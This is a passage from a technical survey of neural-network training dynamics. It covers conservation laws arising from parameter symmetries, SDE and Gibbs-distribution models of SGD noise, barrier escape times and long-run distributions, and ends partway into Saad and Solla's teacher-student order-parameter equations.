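Some combinations of a network's parameters are much easier to predict than the parameters themselves. Kunin, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Mechanics*, tracked the convolutional layers of VGG-16, an image classifier, during SGD. Individual weights moved erratically, but the squared length of each channel's weight vector followed a smooth curve. This is because the network has a symmetry, meaning that certain changes to the weights leave its output unchanged, whatever the data, which restricts how training can move the weights.

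### From a symmetry to a conserved quantity

In physics, Noether's theorem gives a conserved quantity for each continuous symmetry of a system. A similar result holds for gradient flow and is easier to prove. For example, a hidden ReLU neuron with incoming weights v and outgoing weights u contributes uσ(v·x) to the output. Since σ(αz) = ασ(z) for any positive α, multiplying v by α and dividing u by α leaves the output, and therefore the loss, unchanged.

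1. The loss stays the same as α moves away from 1, so its derivative with respect to α is zero there. By the chain rule, v·∇ᵥL − u·∇ᵤL = 0.
2. Gradient flow moves v at the rate −∇ᵥL and u at the rate −∇ᵤL, so ‖v‖² − ‖u‖² changes at the rate −2(v·∇ᵥL − u·∇ᵤL), which is zero.

When the loss has a symmetry, its gradient is always perpendicular to the direction in which the symmetry moves the parameters. Kunin and colleagues prove a general version of this result and apply it to three common symmetries.

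| Change that leaves the loss unchanged | Where it occurs | What gradient flow conserves |
|---|---|---|
| Adding the same number to a group of weights | Weights just before a softmax | Their sum |
| Multiplying a group of weights by a positive number | Weights just before batch normalization, which standardizes a neuron's input over the minibatch | Their squared length |
| Multiplying one group and dividing another | Weights into and out of a ReLU neuron | The difference of their squared lengths |

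Two-layer linear networks have more symmetry than ReLU networks because their hidden neurons can be mixed as well as rescaled. If the network is f(x) = UVᵀx and G is the gradient of the loss L with respect to UVᵀ, then ∇ᵤL = GV and ∇ᵥL = GᵀU. Under gradient flow, UᵀU and VᵀV both change at the rate −(UᵀGV + VᵀGᵀU), so the matrix UᵀU − VᵀV stays constant, a property called layer balance. Its diagonal entries are the differences ‖u‖² − ‖v‖² for each hidden neuron, as in the ReLU case, and its other entries are conserved quantities that ReLU networks lack.

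Not every symmetry produces its own conservation law. With h hidden neurons, the invertible mixing matrices have h² free entries, but UᵀU − VᵀV is symmetric and contains only h(h + 1)/2 separate numbers. Elosegui Borras and Arvanitidis (2026) explain the difference in *Symmetry Breaking at the Edge of Stability via Central Flow Analysis*. A symmetry gives a law in this way only if the direction in which it moves the parameters is the gradient of some function, and rotations of the hidden neurons do not meet this condition.

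### A hundred laws for 79,400 parameters

In *Abide by the Law and Follow the Flow*, Marcotte, Gribonval and Peyré (2023) asked whether gradient flow has conservation laws beyond those commonly reported. They counted an architecture's independent laws from the set of directions its gradients can take, and showed that there are no others for the linear and ReLU networks they examined. A two-layer ReLU network has exactly one law per hidden neuron. With 784 inputs, 100 hidden neurons, 10 outputs and no biases, the network has 100 laws and 79,400 parameters, so the parameters can still move in 79,300 dimensions during training.

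These laws also hold for every dataset, so they can't determine where training ends. Two runs that start from the same weights but learn different labels keep the same conserved values but finish as different networks. In the toy network with loss ½(ab − 1)², gradient flow stays on the hyperbola where a² − b² keeps its initial value, and stops where that hyperbola meets ab = 1. Changing the target from 1 to 2 moves the endpoint along the same hyperbola.

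### From one step to the whole run

A conserved quantity can still rule out some endpoints of training. On the toy network, the bound a² + b² ≥ |a² − b²| keeps gradient flow away from the saddle. Gradient descent doesn't conserve a² − b² exactly, so the same argument needs a bound on how far this quantity drifts.

Write r = ab − 1 for the error. One step sends a to a − ηrb and b to b − ηra. Adding and subtracting these gives

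a + b → (1 − ηr)(a + b)

a − b → (1 + ηr)(a − b)

and multiplying the two lines gives

a² − b² → (1 − η²r²)(a² − b²)

At any step size η, each step reduces the conserved quantity c = a² − b² by exactly a fraction η²r², where r is the current error. The total decrease therefore depends on the sum of r² over the run. Let c₀ and r₀ be the starting values of c and r.

1. Each step multiplies the error by 1 − η(a² + b²) + η²r·ab. If η(|c₀| + 2|r₀| + 2) is at most 2/3, this factor lies between 0 and 1 − η|c|/2.
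2. Suppose that |c| has stayed above |c₀|/2 so far. The error has then shrunk by a factor of at least 1 − η|c₀|/4 per step, and summing the geometric series shows that the squared errors add up to at most 4r₀²/(η|c₀|).
3. The fraction of c lost so far is at most η² times that sum, or 4ηr₀²/|c₀|.
4. If η < |c₀|/(8r₀²), this fraction is less than one half. So |c| can never fall to |c₀|/2, and the supposition in step 2 holds for the whole run.

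As in the proofs for very wide networks, each of the two conditions helps maintain the other. The quantity c drifts by order η² per step, which adds up to order η over the run. Starting from a = 2 and b = 0, c falls from 4 to about 3.97 at η = 0.05 and to about 3.94 at η = 0.1.

Layer balance has supported convergence proofs for some time. Du, Hu and Lee established balance laws for ReLU and linear networks in 2018, and Arora and colleagues built on layer balance in their 2019 convergence analysis of deep linear networks. Zhang and Peyré dispense with any special balance at the start. They stack each neuron's input and output weights into one vector and use a diagonal matrix J, with +1 for the input weights and −1 for the output weights. In their notation, a gradient step multiplies the stacked weights by M = I − ηG, where G contains the gradient with respect to the network's overall matrix.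 G changes sign when it moves past J, so

MJM = J(I − η²G²)

Gradient flow conserves J exactly. The factor I − η²G² is the matrix version of 1 − η²r². One part of the threshold for the learning rate η ensures that the loss falls, and the other limits the accumulated error in J.

The formula allows only a very small step size η, up to about 0.0011 for the toy network started at a = 2 and b = 0. The sharpness at the minimum that gradient flow reaches is √20, so gradient descent is stable there up to η ≈ 0.45, about 400 times larger.

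### Weight decay, momentum and normalization

The toy identity is a case of a general one. When a gradient step changes ‖v‖² − ‖u‖², the terms of order η cancel because of the symmetry, and the exact change is η²(‖∇ᵥL‖² − ‖∇ᵤL‖²). Weight decay, which shrinks all the weights a little at each step, adds a second cause of drift. Writing λ for its strength and letting time advance by η per step, Kunin and colleagues obtain

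d/dt (‖v‖² − ‖u‖²) = −2λ(‖v‖² − ‖u‖²) + η(‖∇ᵥL‖² − ‖∇ᵤL‖²)

They tested this equation and its counterparts for the other two symmetries on VGG-16, trained on Tiny ImageNet for 100 epochs with η = 0.1, minibatches of 256 and several strengths of weight decay. The predicted and measured curves were almost indistinguishable for all three symmetries.

Of these predictions, only the one for the sum of the weights before a softmax can be made before training starts, because that sum decays as e^(−λt). The predictions for squared lengths use gradient norms recorded during the run, so they show only that the equation accounts correctly for the drift. The method covers 12,751 combinations of parameters in VGG-16 with batch normalization, a network with more than 14 million parameters.

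Under momentum, the sum of the softmax weights behaves like a mass on a spring with friction. For λ = 0.005, Kunin and colleagues predicted a smooth decay at momentum coefficients of 0 and 0.9 and an oscillation at 0.99, and the measured sums matched. In *Keep the Momentum* (2024), Marcotte, Gribonval and Peyré show that a two-layer ReLU network without biases has no conserved function under momentum. In linear networks, however, Zhang and Peyré show that for two neurons with weights x₁ and x₂ and velocities y₁ and y₂, the quantity x₁·y₂ − x₂·y₁ decays exactly as e^(−γt), where γ is the friction. This quantity resembles the angular momentum of a spinning object slowed by friction.

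The broken law matters in practice under batch normalization, where the gradient is perpendicular to the weight vector w. By Pythagoras's theorem, every step without weight decay therefore adds η²‖∇L‖² to ‖w‖². Only the direction of w affects the output, and the same η turns a longer vector through a smaller angle. The squared length thus accumulates squared gradients and shortens the effective step, much as RMSProp does by design. Tanaka and Kunin (2021), in *Noether's Learning Dynamics*, develop this analogy and stress that a symmetry of the loss need not be a symmetry of the training dynamics. With weight decay, growth and shrinkage eventually balance, and Kunin and colleagues' equations then imply a turn of √(2ηλ) per step regardless of the task, which is about a quarter of a degree at η = 0.1 and λ = 0.0001.

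### When the law has to break

At larger step sizes, gradient descent sometimes can't converge unless it breaks the conservation law. On the toy network, the sharpness at a minimum is a² + b² = √(c² + 4). Suppose training starts at a = 1.4 and b = 0.2, where c = 1.92. Gradient flow keeps c at 1.92 and ends at a sharpness of 2.77. With η = 0.9, the stability threshold 2/η is about 2.22, so gradient descent can't converge to that minimum. The minima that are stable at this step size all have |c| below 2√(1/η² − 1), or about 0.97.

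Elosegui Borras and Arvanitidis derived how the central flow changes the imbalance c on this loss. While the parameters oscillate along one unstable direction, the flow always pushes c towards zero. Once the oscillation stops, c stays constant, usually at a nonzero value. In their three simulations, the final imbalance was at the stability limit. But gradient descent can overshoot that limit. From a = 1.4 and b = 0.2, c goes from 1.92 to 1.11 to 0.68 in two steps and ends near 0.24. This run loses most of its imbalance before there are enough oscillations for the central flow to average over.

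Larger networks are less predictable. In a linear network with two hidden neurons, the drift has a single direction in the space of conservation laws at any moment, but that direction changed during training, and none of the three laws held for the whole run. In ReLU networks, a neuron's imbalance can grow or shrink. The ReLU drift formula also assumes that the oscillation does not switch any neuron on or off for any training example. In the simulated runs, this assumption failed in fewer than ten steps.

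### Gradient noise and entropic forces

In full-batch training, the drift stops when the gradient vanishes, but in minibatch training it may never stop. The symmetry holds for each example's loss, so the exact one-step identity applies to each minibatch with its own gradient. At a minimum of the average loss, the drift can continue because the squares of the minibatch gradients don't average to zero, even though the gradients themselves do.

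Suppose the toy network's target is 0.5 or 1.5 with equal probability at each step. At ab = 1 the error is then always ±0.5, and with η = 0.1 each step multiplies a² − b² by 0.9975. Ignoring small fluctuations in ab, the imbalance halves about every 280 steps. A run from a = 2 and b = 0 first fits the average target, then moves slowly along the curve ab = 1 towards a = b = 1 while the network's output hardly changes. The endpoint doesn't depend on the size of the initial imbalance. The starting point only determines whether the run approaches (1, 1) or (−1, −1), which are related by a discrete symmetry.

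*Parameter Symmetry and Noise Equilibrium of Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Ziyin, Li and colleagues, 2024) proves that, for a broad class of symmetries that includes rescaling, gradient noise moves the parameters steadily along the symmetry direction towards a unique point that doesn't depend on the initialization.

Ziyin, Xu and Chuang (2025), in *Neural Thermodynamics*, describe the same drift as a force. To first order in η, they show, SGD follows gradient flow on

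F(θ) = L(θ) + γ‖θ‖² + (η/4) E‖g‖²

where g is a minibatch gradient, E is the average over minibatches and γ now sets the weight decay. The last term is the minibatch version of Barrett and Dherin's correction. Ziyin and colleagues call it an effective entropy, and its gradient an entropic force, although it measures the size of the updates and doesn't count states as entropy in physics does. They prove that the only continuous symmetries that can survive in F are ones that preserve the length of θ, such as rotations. Discrete symmetries that preserve length, such as swapping two hidden neurons, always survive.

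For layers i and j of a ReLU network, with weights Wᵢ and Wⱼ and minibatch gradients gᵢ and gⱼ, every local minimum of F satisfies

η(E‖gᵢ‖² − E‖gⱼ‖²) = 4γ(‖Wᵢ‖² − ‖Wⱼ‖²)

Setting the average one-step drift to zero gives the same condition. Layers end up with gradients of equal size when there is no weight decay, and with weights of equal size when weight decay is on and η goes to zero. In experiments with four-layer linear and ReLU networks without weight decay, the gradient imbalance between layers approached zero.

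SGD therefore has no built-in preference for flat minima. An example is a two-layer linear network that learns to copy two inputs, with label noise of variance 1 on one output and 0.01 on the other. Ziyin and colleagues' formula gives the minimum of F a total curvature (the sum of the Hessian's eigenvalues) 2.3 times that of the flattest minimum. With equal noise on both outputs, the minimum of F is also the flattest. But their theory keeps only the first-order term in η, and that term can't explain why the sharpness and the entropy term eventually rose together in one of their runs. They attribute this to higher-order effects, which grow with the curvature.

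They also use the force to explain why separately trained networks develop similar internal representations. For deep linear networks without weight decay, they prove that at the global minimum of F every hidden layer of one network matches every hidden layer of another, up to rotation and scale. They present this as a proof of the "Platonic representation hypothesis", the idea that different models converge on a shared representation of the world, but the proof covers only deep linear networks that reach that minimum. For nonlinear networks the evidence is experimental, and the alignment disappeared under strong weight decay, as the theory predicts.

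Zhang and Peyré prove that full-batch gradient descent converges at finite step sizes, using a conservation law that holds only approximately. Ziyin and colleagues conclude that explanations of SGD based on conservation laws are questionable unless the learning rate η is infinitesimal, which is too strong for the full-batch case. Zhang and Peyré's proof works because the sum of squared gradients is finite. When minibatch gradients still differ at the minimum, that sum grows in proportion to the number of steps, and only the noise limits how far the conserved quantity can drift. Whether it drifts far in practice depends on the length of the run, because the drift is of order η² per step while fitting the data proceeds at order η.

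*Thermodynamic Irreversibility of Training Algorithms* (Ziyin, Ren and colleagues, 2026) connects the same term, (η/4)‖∇L‖², to the direction of time. If a gradient step on the parabola ½Sx² is followed by a step back along the gradient at the new point, the result is (1 − η²S²)x instead of x. The paper shows that four quantities lead to the term at leading order: this mismatch, the error of approximating discrete steps by a smooth flow, a correction from repeatedly halving the time step, and a suitably rescaled rate of entropy production. The entropy calculation requires adding artificial noise and then letting it shrink to zero, because the entropy production of a noiseless update is infinite.

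As a test, they trained a two-layer transformer with Adam to reverse sequences of 16 tokens, with 5% of the target tokens corrupted. After up to 1,000 steps, they multiplied or divided the learning rate by five. The higher rate led to smaller fluctuations in the updates, whereas in a simple linear model it led to larger ones. In the 2025 experiments, the gradients of an image classifier similarly grew when the learning rate dropped from 0.1 to 0.01. An entropic force would have this effect, but so might the edge of stability, which also confines training at higher learning rates to flatter regions. Neither experiment distinguishes between these two explanations.

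## Gradient noise treated as temperature

The entropic force is an average effect of gradient noise. The noise also scatters the parameters, so a run can climb out of a valley that gradient flow would never leave. Physicists have studied the similar problem of a particle sliding downhill while heat jostles it for over a century. Theorists have borrowed their equations to ask where SGD spends its time and how long it takes to move between valleys.

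### From one minibatch step to a random path

Let Σ(θ) be the covariance matrix of the minibatch gradient, which measures how much the gradient varies from one minibatch to the next. A single SGD step then has average −η∇L and covariance η²Σ.

The aim is to find a continuous process that matches both. As in gradient flow, each step takes time η. The noise comes from Brownian motion W, whose coordinates each change over a time η by a random amount with mean zero and variance η. The stochastic differential equation (SDE)

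dX = −∇L(X) dt + √η Σ(X)^(1/2) dW

therefore moves X by −η∇L on average in a time η, with covariance η × Σ × η = η²Σ, to leading order.

Averaging the gradient over a batch of B independent examples divides Σ by B, so the strength of the noise depends on η/B. *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (Huang and Deng, 2026) describes this ratio as an effective temperature. Multiplying η and B by the same number leaves the SDE unchanged, which suggests the linear scaling rule, under which a batch eight times larger should have a learning rate eight times larger. For adaptive optimizers such as Adam, *On the SDEs and Scaling Rules for Adaptive Gradient Algorithms* (2022) derives a square-root rule instead, so the learning rate should grow by a factor of √8 for the same increase in batch size. With full batches, Σ is zero and the SDE reduces to gradient flow, which cannot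 describe the edge of stability.

### Where the density settles

The Fokker–Planck equation describes p(θ, t), the probability density of the parameters over many runs, instead of a single path. Suppose for now that the noise has the same variance σ² in every direction and at every point. The equation is then

∂p/∂t = ∇·[p∇L + ½ησ²∇p]

Probability behaves like a fluid whose total amount never changes. The first term in the bracket carries it downhill, and the second spreads it from crowded regions to empty ones. (A network has far too many parameters for anyone to solve this equation directly, which is one reason physicists look for order parameters that summarize the system.)

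The density stops changing when the two flows cancel everywhere, so that p∇L = −½ησ²∇p. Dividing by p gives ∇log p = −2∇L/(ησ²), and therefore

p(θ) ∝ exp(−2L(θ)/(ησ²))

This is the Gibbs distribution from physics, with the loss as energy and ½ησ² as temperature. At ησ² = 0.01, a point whose loss is 0.01 higher than another's is e² ≈ 7.4 times less likely.

The formula works only if the loss rises fast enough in every direction. Otherwise, the total probability is infinite. Sun's toy loss ½(ab − 1)² doesn't meet this condition because its minima form curves that run off to infinity. With equal noise everywhere, the parameters would wander along these curves and never settle into a stationary distribution unless weight decay were added.

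### The time to cross a barrier

Suppose a one-dimensional loss L has a valley with its bottom at a, next to a barrier with its top at b. Let ΔL be the height of the barrier and let D = ½ησ². The flow of probability to the right is J = −pL′ − Dp′ = −D e^(−L/D) (p e^(L/D))′.

1. Start many runs in the valley, and remove each one when it reaches a point c beyond the barrier, so that p(c) = 0. If escapes are rare, J is nearly the same everywhere between a and c.
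2. Multiply both sides by e^(L/D) and integrate from a to c. This gives J ∫ e^(L/D) dx = D p(a) e^(L(a)/D).
3. When D is small, nearly all of the integral comes from near the top of the barrier, so it grows like e^(L(b)/D).
4. J is therefore proportional to e^(−ΔL/D), apart from factors that vary much more slowly, and the average escape time grows like exp(2ΔL/(ησ²)).

This is Kramers' escape problem. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) notes that the same exponential appears in Arrhenius's 1889 law for chemical reaction rates. Doing the integrals more carefully adds a factor of 2π/√(S_a S_b), where S_a is the curvature at the bottom and S_b is the size of the curvature at the top. The table uses ΔL = 0.05, σ² = 1 and S_a = S_b = 1.

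| η | ησ² | exp(2ΔL/(ησ²)) | Average escape time in steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.02 | 148 | 47,000 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 2.2 × 10⁴ | 14 million |
| 0.005 | 0.005 | 4.9 × 10⁸ | 610 billion |

Halving the learning rate squares the exponential factor. It also doubles the number of steps per unit of time, but that effect is much smaller.

With many parameters, the width of the pass matters as well as its height. For each direction across the path, Kramers' formula multiplies the escape time by the square root of the ratio of the curvature at the pass to the curvature at the bottom. *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) proposes that such escapes cause grokking, in which a network starts to generalize long after it has fitted its training data. The paper studies linear networks in 170 dimensions, where the pass is much wider than the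 valley in most directions. If the pass had half the valley's curvature in all 169 directions across the path, the escape time would be shorter by a factor of about 3 × 10²⁵. That factor doesn't depend on η, so the height of a barrier can be estimated from how escape slows down as η shrinks, but the total waiting time can't.

### What is proved, and a test on real training

Li, Tai and E (2018), in *Stochastic Modified Equations and Dynamics of Stochastic Gradient Algorithms I*, proved that the SDE approximates SGD accurately over a fixed time T as η shrinks. For any sufficiently smooth function of the parameters that grows no faster than a polynomial, such as the squared distance from a point, the expected values under SGD and the SDE differ by at most Cη at every step up to time T, where C does not depend on η. The proof replaces the SDE with SGD one step at a time. Each replacement adds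 an error of order η², and over T/η steps these errors add up to order η. Adding Barrett and Dherin's term (η/4)‖∇L‖² to the loss in the SDE reduces the total error to order η².

The theorem compares probability distributions rather than individual paths, so the minibatch noise doesn't have to be Gaussian. But C depends on T, the number of parameters and how fast the gradients can change, and Li, Tai and E do not estimate it tightly. Escape times grow exponentially in 1/η, so they exceed any fixed T when η is small enough. The theorem therefore doesn't justify using the SDE for escape times or stationary distributions.

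On the parabola ½Sx² with gradient noise of variance σ², SGD has a stationary variance of ησ²/(S(2 − ηS)), while the SDE gives ησ²/(2S). The SDE's value is 5% too low at ηS = 0.1 and 50% too low at ηS = 1. At ηS = 2, the SDE's variance is still finite, although SGD no longer settles.

Testing the SDE on a real network by simulating it directly would require computing a full gradient and a noise covariance at every tiny time step. *On the Validity of Modeling SGD with Stochastic Differential Equations (SDEs)* (Li, Malladi and Arora, 2021) gives a method that needs less computation. It divides the learning rate by a number l and combines the gradients of two independent minibatches so that the average stays the same but the covariance grows l-fold. For l = 5, the combination is twice the first gradient minus the second, which multiplies the covariance by 2² + 1² = 5. As l grows, this procedure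 provably approaches the SDE for the original learning rate.

They trained a 32-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 for 300 epochs with l up to 32. At η = 0.8 and a batch size of 128, the accuracy curves matched those of SGD. At η = 6.4 and a batch size of 1,024, the accuracy curves converged to a different curve from SGD's. Both settings have the same SDE under the linear scaling rule, but SGD follows it only with the smaller batch.

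For networks with normalization layers, if the total variance of the minibatch gradient at equilibrium is smaller than the squared length of the full gradient, then SGD and the SDE provably differ by a factor of more than √2 in at least one of three statistics: the squared length of the weights, the squared length of the gradient, or the noise variance. Larger batches reduce the variance, which makes this failure more likely. Measurements from one small-batch run predicted fairly well where the linear scaling rule would break down.

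These tests support the SDE as a model of ordinary small-batch training, at least for accuracy. They don't test its predictions for rare barrier crossings, because two processes can have the same accuracy curves but very different chances of a rare event. *Adaptive Methods through the Lens of SDEs* (2024) treats SDEs mainly as simplifying tools for building intuition, which seems sensible at large step sizes.

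### Uneven, changing and heavy-tailed noise

Real gradient noise varies greatly with direction. With n training examples, Σ has rank at most n − 1, so a network with more parameters than examples has directions with no noise. *Stochastic Differential Equations models for Least-Squares Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2024) argues that an SDE has to reproduce this degeneracy to capture how SGD behaves on a finite dataset.

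Huang and Deng report that the noise also tends to be strongest in the directions where the loss curves most, though they warn that the usual approximation behind this claim can be poor. If the noise variance were exactly proportional to the curvature, the parameters would spread equally far in every direction around a minimum, whereas under the Gibbs distribution they would spread less in steep directions. When the noise and the curvature don't share the same axes, probability keeps flowing even after the density stops changing. The parameters then keep circulating around the minimum, and no function of the loss alone gives their distribution.

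Noise that grows with curvature also makes sharp valleys easier to leave. Suppose the noise variance throughout a valley is c times the curvature S at its bottom. The escape factor is then exp(2ΔL/(ηcS)). If this factor is e²⁰ for a flat valley, it is e¹⁰ for an equally deep valley with twice the curvature, so SGD leaves the sharper valley about 22,000 times sooner. In a model with one sharp and one flat valley, *Noise-Driven Exploration and Transient Freezing Select Flat Minima in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2026) likewise finds that uneven noise increases the share of time spent in the flat one.

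The noise can also change during the climb. For squared error, its variance tends to grow with the loss. If σ² = cL, each small rise dL adds 2dL/(ηcL) to the exponent, and the escape factor becomes

(L_b/L_a)^(2/(ηc))

where L_a and L_b are the losses at the bottom and the top. Take L_a = 0.01 and L_b = 0.06, so that the barrier is again 0.05, and choose c so that ησ² = 0.01 at the bottom. The factor is then 6² = 36, compared with 22,000 for constant noise. At half the learning rate it is 1,296. If the loss at the bottom is zero, the noise vanishes there and SGD never escapes.

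Mori and colleagues derived a law of this type in 2021. The formula above is a power of the loss ratio with η in the exponent, so escape still slows exponentially as η shrinks. Huang and Deng describe the law as a power law in the learning rate, which does not match this formula.

Heavy-tailed noise, in which very large values are much more common than under a Gaussian, would change how long the parameters take to escape a valley. Suppose the chance of a gradient error larger than z falls off like z^(−α). A single jump can then carry the parameters out of a valley of width w, and the waiting time grows like (w/η)^α, where η is the learning rate. The waiting time hardly depends on the height of the barrier. With α = 1.5, halving η makes the wait only about 2.8 times as long.

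*Global Dynamics of Heavy-Tailed SGDs in Nonconvex Loss Landscape* (2025) proves that SGD with heavy-tailed noise and a cap on the size of each jump stays longer in wider valleys and, at small learning rates, spends almost all its time around the widest minima. In the paper's deep-learning experiments, an optimizer with this kind of noise found flatter solutions than standard SGD did, and they generalized better.

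Researchers still disagree about whether ordinary minibatch noise is heavy-tailed. Simsekli and colleagues reported heavy tails in 2019, but Li, Malladi and Arora proved that the measurement method could classify Gaussian noise as non-Gaussian. They also trained a network on CIFAR-10 with artificial Gaussian noise that had the same covariance as the minibatch noise. The network reached 89.3% test accuracy, compared with 89.4% for SGD and 75.5% for full-batch gradient descent. Heavy tails were therefore not necessary for good accuracy in that setting, though the minibatch noise may still have had them.

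### From transition costs to the long run

Large-deviation theory estimates the probabilities of rare events, and it can extend the analysis of one barrier to a whole landscape. Azizian, Iutzeler and colleagues (2024), in *What is the long-run distribution of stochastic gradient descent?*, apply it directly to SGD's discrete steps, which avoids the fixed time limit of the SDE theorem. They assign each path γ(t) a cost, called its action. For Gaussian noise of equal variance, it is

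A(γ) = ∫ ‖γ′ + ∇L(γ)‖²/(2σ²) dt

The probability that SGD stays close to the path is roughly e^(−A/η). Following gradient flow costs nothing, because then γ′ = −∇L. To find the cost of climbing, expand the square:

‖γ′ + ∇L‖² = ‖γ′ − ∇L‖² + 4γ′·∇L

The last term integrates to four times the total change in loss, so any path that climbs by ΔL has an action of at least 2ΔL/σ². The path with the least action follows gradient flow in reverse. This recovers the escape factor exp(2ΔL/(ησ²)) in any number of dimensions.

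Azizian and colleagues then treat the landscape as a graph. Each connected set of stationary points is a node, and the weight of the arrow from node i to node j is the smallest action of any path from i to j. The energy E_i of a node is the smallest total weight of a set of arrows that leads from every other node to i. They prove that at small η, the long-run share of time spent near node i is roughly proportional to exp(−E_i/η).

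Suppose minimum A has loss 0.1, minimum B has loss 0, and the pass between them has loss 0.15. The energy of B is that of the transition from A to B, 0.1/σ², and the energy of A is that of the transition back, 0.3/σ². At ησ² = 0.01, SGD therefore spends about e²⁰ times longer near B than near A. The height of the pass cancels out of the energy difference, and the result agrees with the Gibbs distribution.

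Suppose the noise variance is only σ²/4 on A's side of the pass. The effective barrier to leaving A is then 0.4/σ², which is higher than the barrier to leaving B. SGD therefore spends about e¹⁰ times longer near A than near B, even though A has the higher loss. Azizian and colleagues prove that, in general, SGD need not spend most of its time near the global minimum. They also prove that it spends exponentially less time near each saddle or local maximum than near some local minimum.

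A second paper by Azizian, Iutzeler and colleagues, *The global convergence time of stochastic gradient descent in non-convex landscapes* (2025), proves bounds on how long SGD takes to reach a global minimum. For any ε > 0 and small enough η, the average number of steps lies between exp((E − ε)/η) and exp((E + ε)/η), where E depends on the starting point. The bounds match only on an exponential scale. If E/η = 20 and ε is a tenth of E, the upper bound is about 55 times the lower.

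The energy E depends on the traps SGD may fall into as well as on the shortest route. One test used a function of two variables with three minima and started SGD near the middle one. Some runs crossed directly to the global minimum, while others first fell into a deeper trap on the far side. The theory predicts that escaping from this trap determines how the average time to reach the global minimum grows as the learning rate η shrinks. In 500 runs at each learning rate, the logarithm of the average time grew in proportion to 1/η, and a line with the predicted slope fitted almost as well as the best straight line (R² of 0.97 compared with 0.99).

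If every local minimum of the loss is global, E is zero and the time is no longer exponential in 1/η. Azizian and colleagues cite results that rule out non-global minima for some networks with a hidden layer of at least n units, where n is the number of training examples. Other results show that these minima are arbitrarily shallow at widths of order √n, which is about 224 for the 50,000 images of CIFAR-10.

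The main assumptions in both papers are quite restrictive for neural networks:

- The loss must be twice differentiable and go to infinity in every direction, which excludes ReLU and usually requires weight decay.
- A single smoothness constant β must apply everywhere, as in the descent lemma.
- The stationary points must form finitely many connected sets.
- The noise must have no heavy tails, and it must have positive variance in every direction at every point.

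Minibatch noise alone violates the last condition in any network with more parameters than training examples. The condition also excludes networks that fit every example exactly, because the noise vanishes at such a minimum. Azizian and colleagues leave this case for later work.

### Are the waiting times practical?

With the constants from the escape table and η = 0.01, SGD takes 100,000 steps on average to cross a barrier of about 0.025. Training ten times longer raises the height it can cross to only about 0.037. SGD will therefore either cross a barrier quickly or almost certainly not cross it at all. *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (2026) calls noise "a costly and indirect mechanism" for leaving a bad valley. When ordinary training reaches a low loss in a realistic number of steps, the more likely explanation is that it met no high barriers.

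More noise speeds up escape but also keeps the parameters further from the minimum. Under the Gibbs distribution, each of d directions adds ησ²/4 to the average loss in a parabolic valley. Keeping the total excess loss below ε requires ησ² < 4ε/d, which makes the escape factor at least exp(dΔL/(2ε)). For d = 1,000, ΔL = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, this bound is e²⁵⁰⁰. *From Quantum Tunneling to Classical Optimization through Instantons* (2026) also concludes that the best escape time at a fixed noise level is exponential in the dimension.

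Practitioners avoid this trade-off by lowering the learning rate during training. *Learning Rate Decay Can Exponentially Accelerate SGD for Global Optimization* (Ozgul, Herman and colleagues, 2026) studies losses that, after a suitable rotation, are sums of separate functions of a few coordinates each. It proves that on some of these losses, SGD with a fixed learning rate of order ε/d takes a number of steps exponential in d to get within ε of the minimum, while SGD with a suitable decay schedule needs only a number polynomial in d and 1/ε.

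In a simple case, each coordinate has its own pair of valleys, one deeper than the other by δ, with a barrier ΔL between them. At temperature D, a coordinate is in the shallower valley with probability about e^(−δ/D). For all d coordinates to be in their deeper valleys, D must be about δ/ln d. Crossing a barrier at that temperature takes about e^(ΔL/D) = d^(ΔL/δ) time, which is a power of d. After that, the learning rate can fall quickly, because no coordinate needs to cross a barrier again.

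The proof assumes Gaussian noise and needs a further assumption to extend the result from the continuous process to SGD. A neural network's parameters also don't separate into small groups, since each layer's output depends on the layers before it. Ozgul and colleagues expect similar gains when the coordinates interact weakly, but haven't proved this.

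## Statistical physics of the whole training run

Since nobody can solve the Fokker–Planck equation for a real network, theorists look for order parameters, a few summary numbers whose evolution they can calculate without following the individual weights. Physicists similarly describe a gas by its pressure and temperature. A litre of air holds more than 10²² molecules, but these quantities obey simple laws because the individual motions average out.

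### Fifteen numbers for three million weights

In the classic example, from the mid-1990s, Saad and Solla's *Dynamics of On-Line Gradient Descent Learning for Multilayer Neural Networks* studies a two-layer student network that learns to imitate a teacher network. In the simplest case both have h hidden neurons. The student's output is Σ g(Jᵢ·ξ) and the teacher's is Σ g(Bₙ·ξ), where Jᵢ and Bₙ are weight vectors and g(x) = erf(x/√2) is an S-shaped activation. The input ξ has N independent random components with mean zero and variance one. Training changes only the Jᵢ, and every step uses a fresh example.

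The order parameters are inner products of weight vectors, called overlaps:

- Rᵢₙ = Jᵢ·Bₙ measures how far student neuron i resembles teacher neuron n.
- Qᵢₖ = Jᵢ·Jₖ compares two student neurons, and Qᵢᵢ is the squared length of Jᵢ.
- Tₙₘ = Bₙ·Bₘ compares two teacher neurons and never changes.

With h = 3, there are nine values of R and six different values of Q. If N is a million, the student has three million weights but only 15 changing order parameters. Their equations follow from a single update.

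1. Write xᵢ = Jᵢ·ξ and yₙ = Bₙ·ξ. The learning rate is η/N, so a step adds (η/N)δᵢξ to Jᵢ, where δᵢ is g′(xᵢ) times the teacher's output minus the student's.
2. Taking the inner product with Bₙ shows that Rᵢₙ changes by (η/N)δᵢyₙ. In the same way, Qᵢₖ changes by (η/N)(δᵢxₖ + δₖxᵢ) + (η²/N²)δᵢδₖ‖ξ‖². Since ‖ξ‖² is close to N, the last term is about (η²/N)δᵢδₖ.
3. Each step therefore moves an overlap by only about 1/N. Over many steps, but far fewer than N, the overlaps hardly move while the randomness of the examples averages out. If α is the number of examples divided by N, then

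dRᵢₙ/dα = η⟨δᵢyₙ⟩

dQᵢₖ/dα = η⟨δᵢxₖ + δₖxᵢ⟩ + η²⟨δᵢδₖ⟩

4. The averages involve ξ only through the x's and y's. Each of these is a sum of many small independent terms, so together they follow a Gaussian distribution with mean zero, and their covariances are exactly Q, R and T. The right-hand sides are therefore functions of the overlaps alone.

Physicists call such a system closed, because it needs no information about individual weights. Saad and Solla, in *On-Line Learning in Multilayer Neural Networks*, give the averages explicitly. For one student neuron and one teacher neuron of length one, their formulas reduce to

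dR/dα = (2η/[π(1 + Q)]) × [(1 + Q − R²)/√(2(1 + Q) − R²) − R/√(1 + 2Q)]

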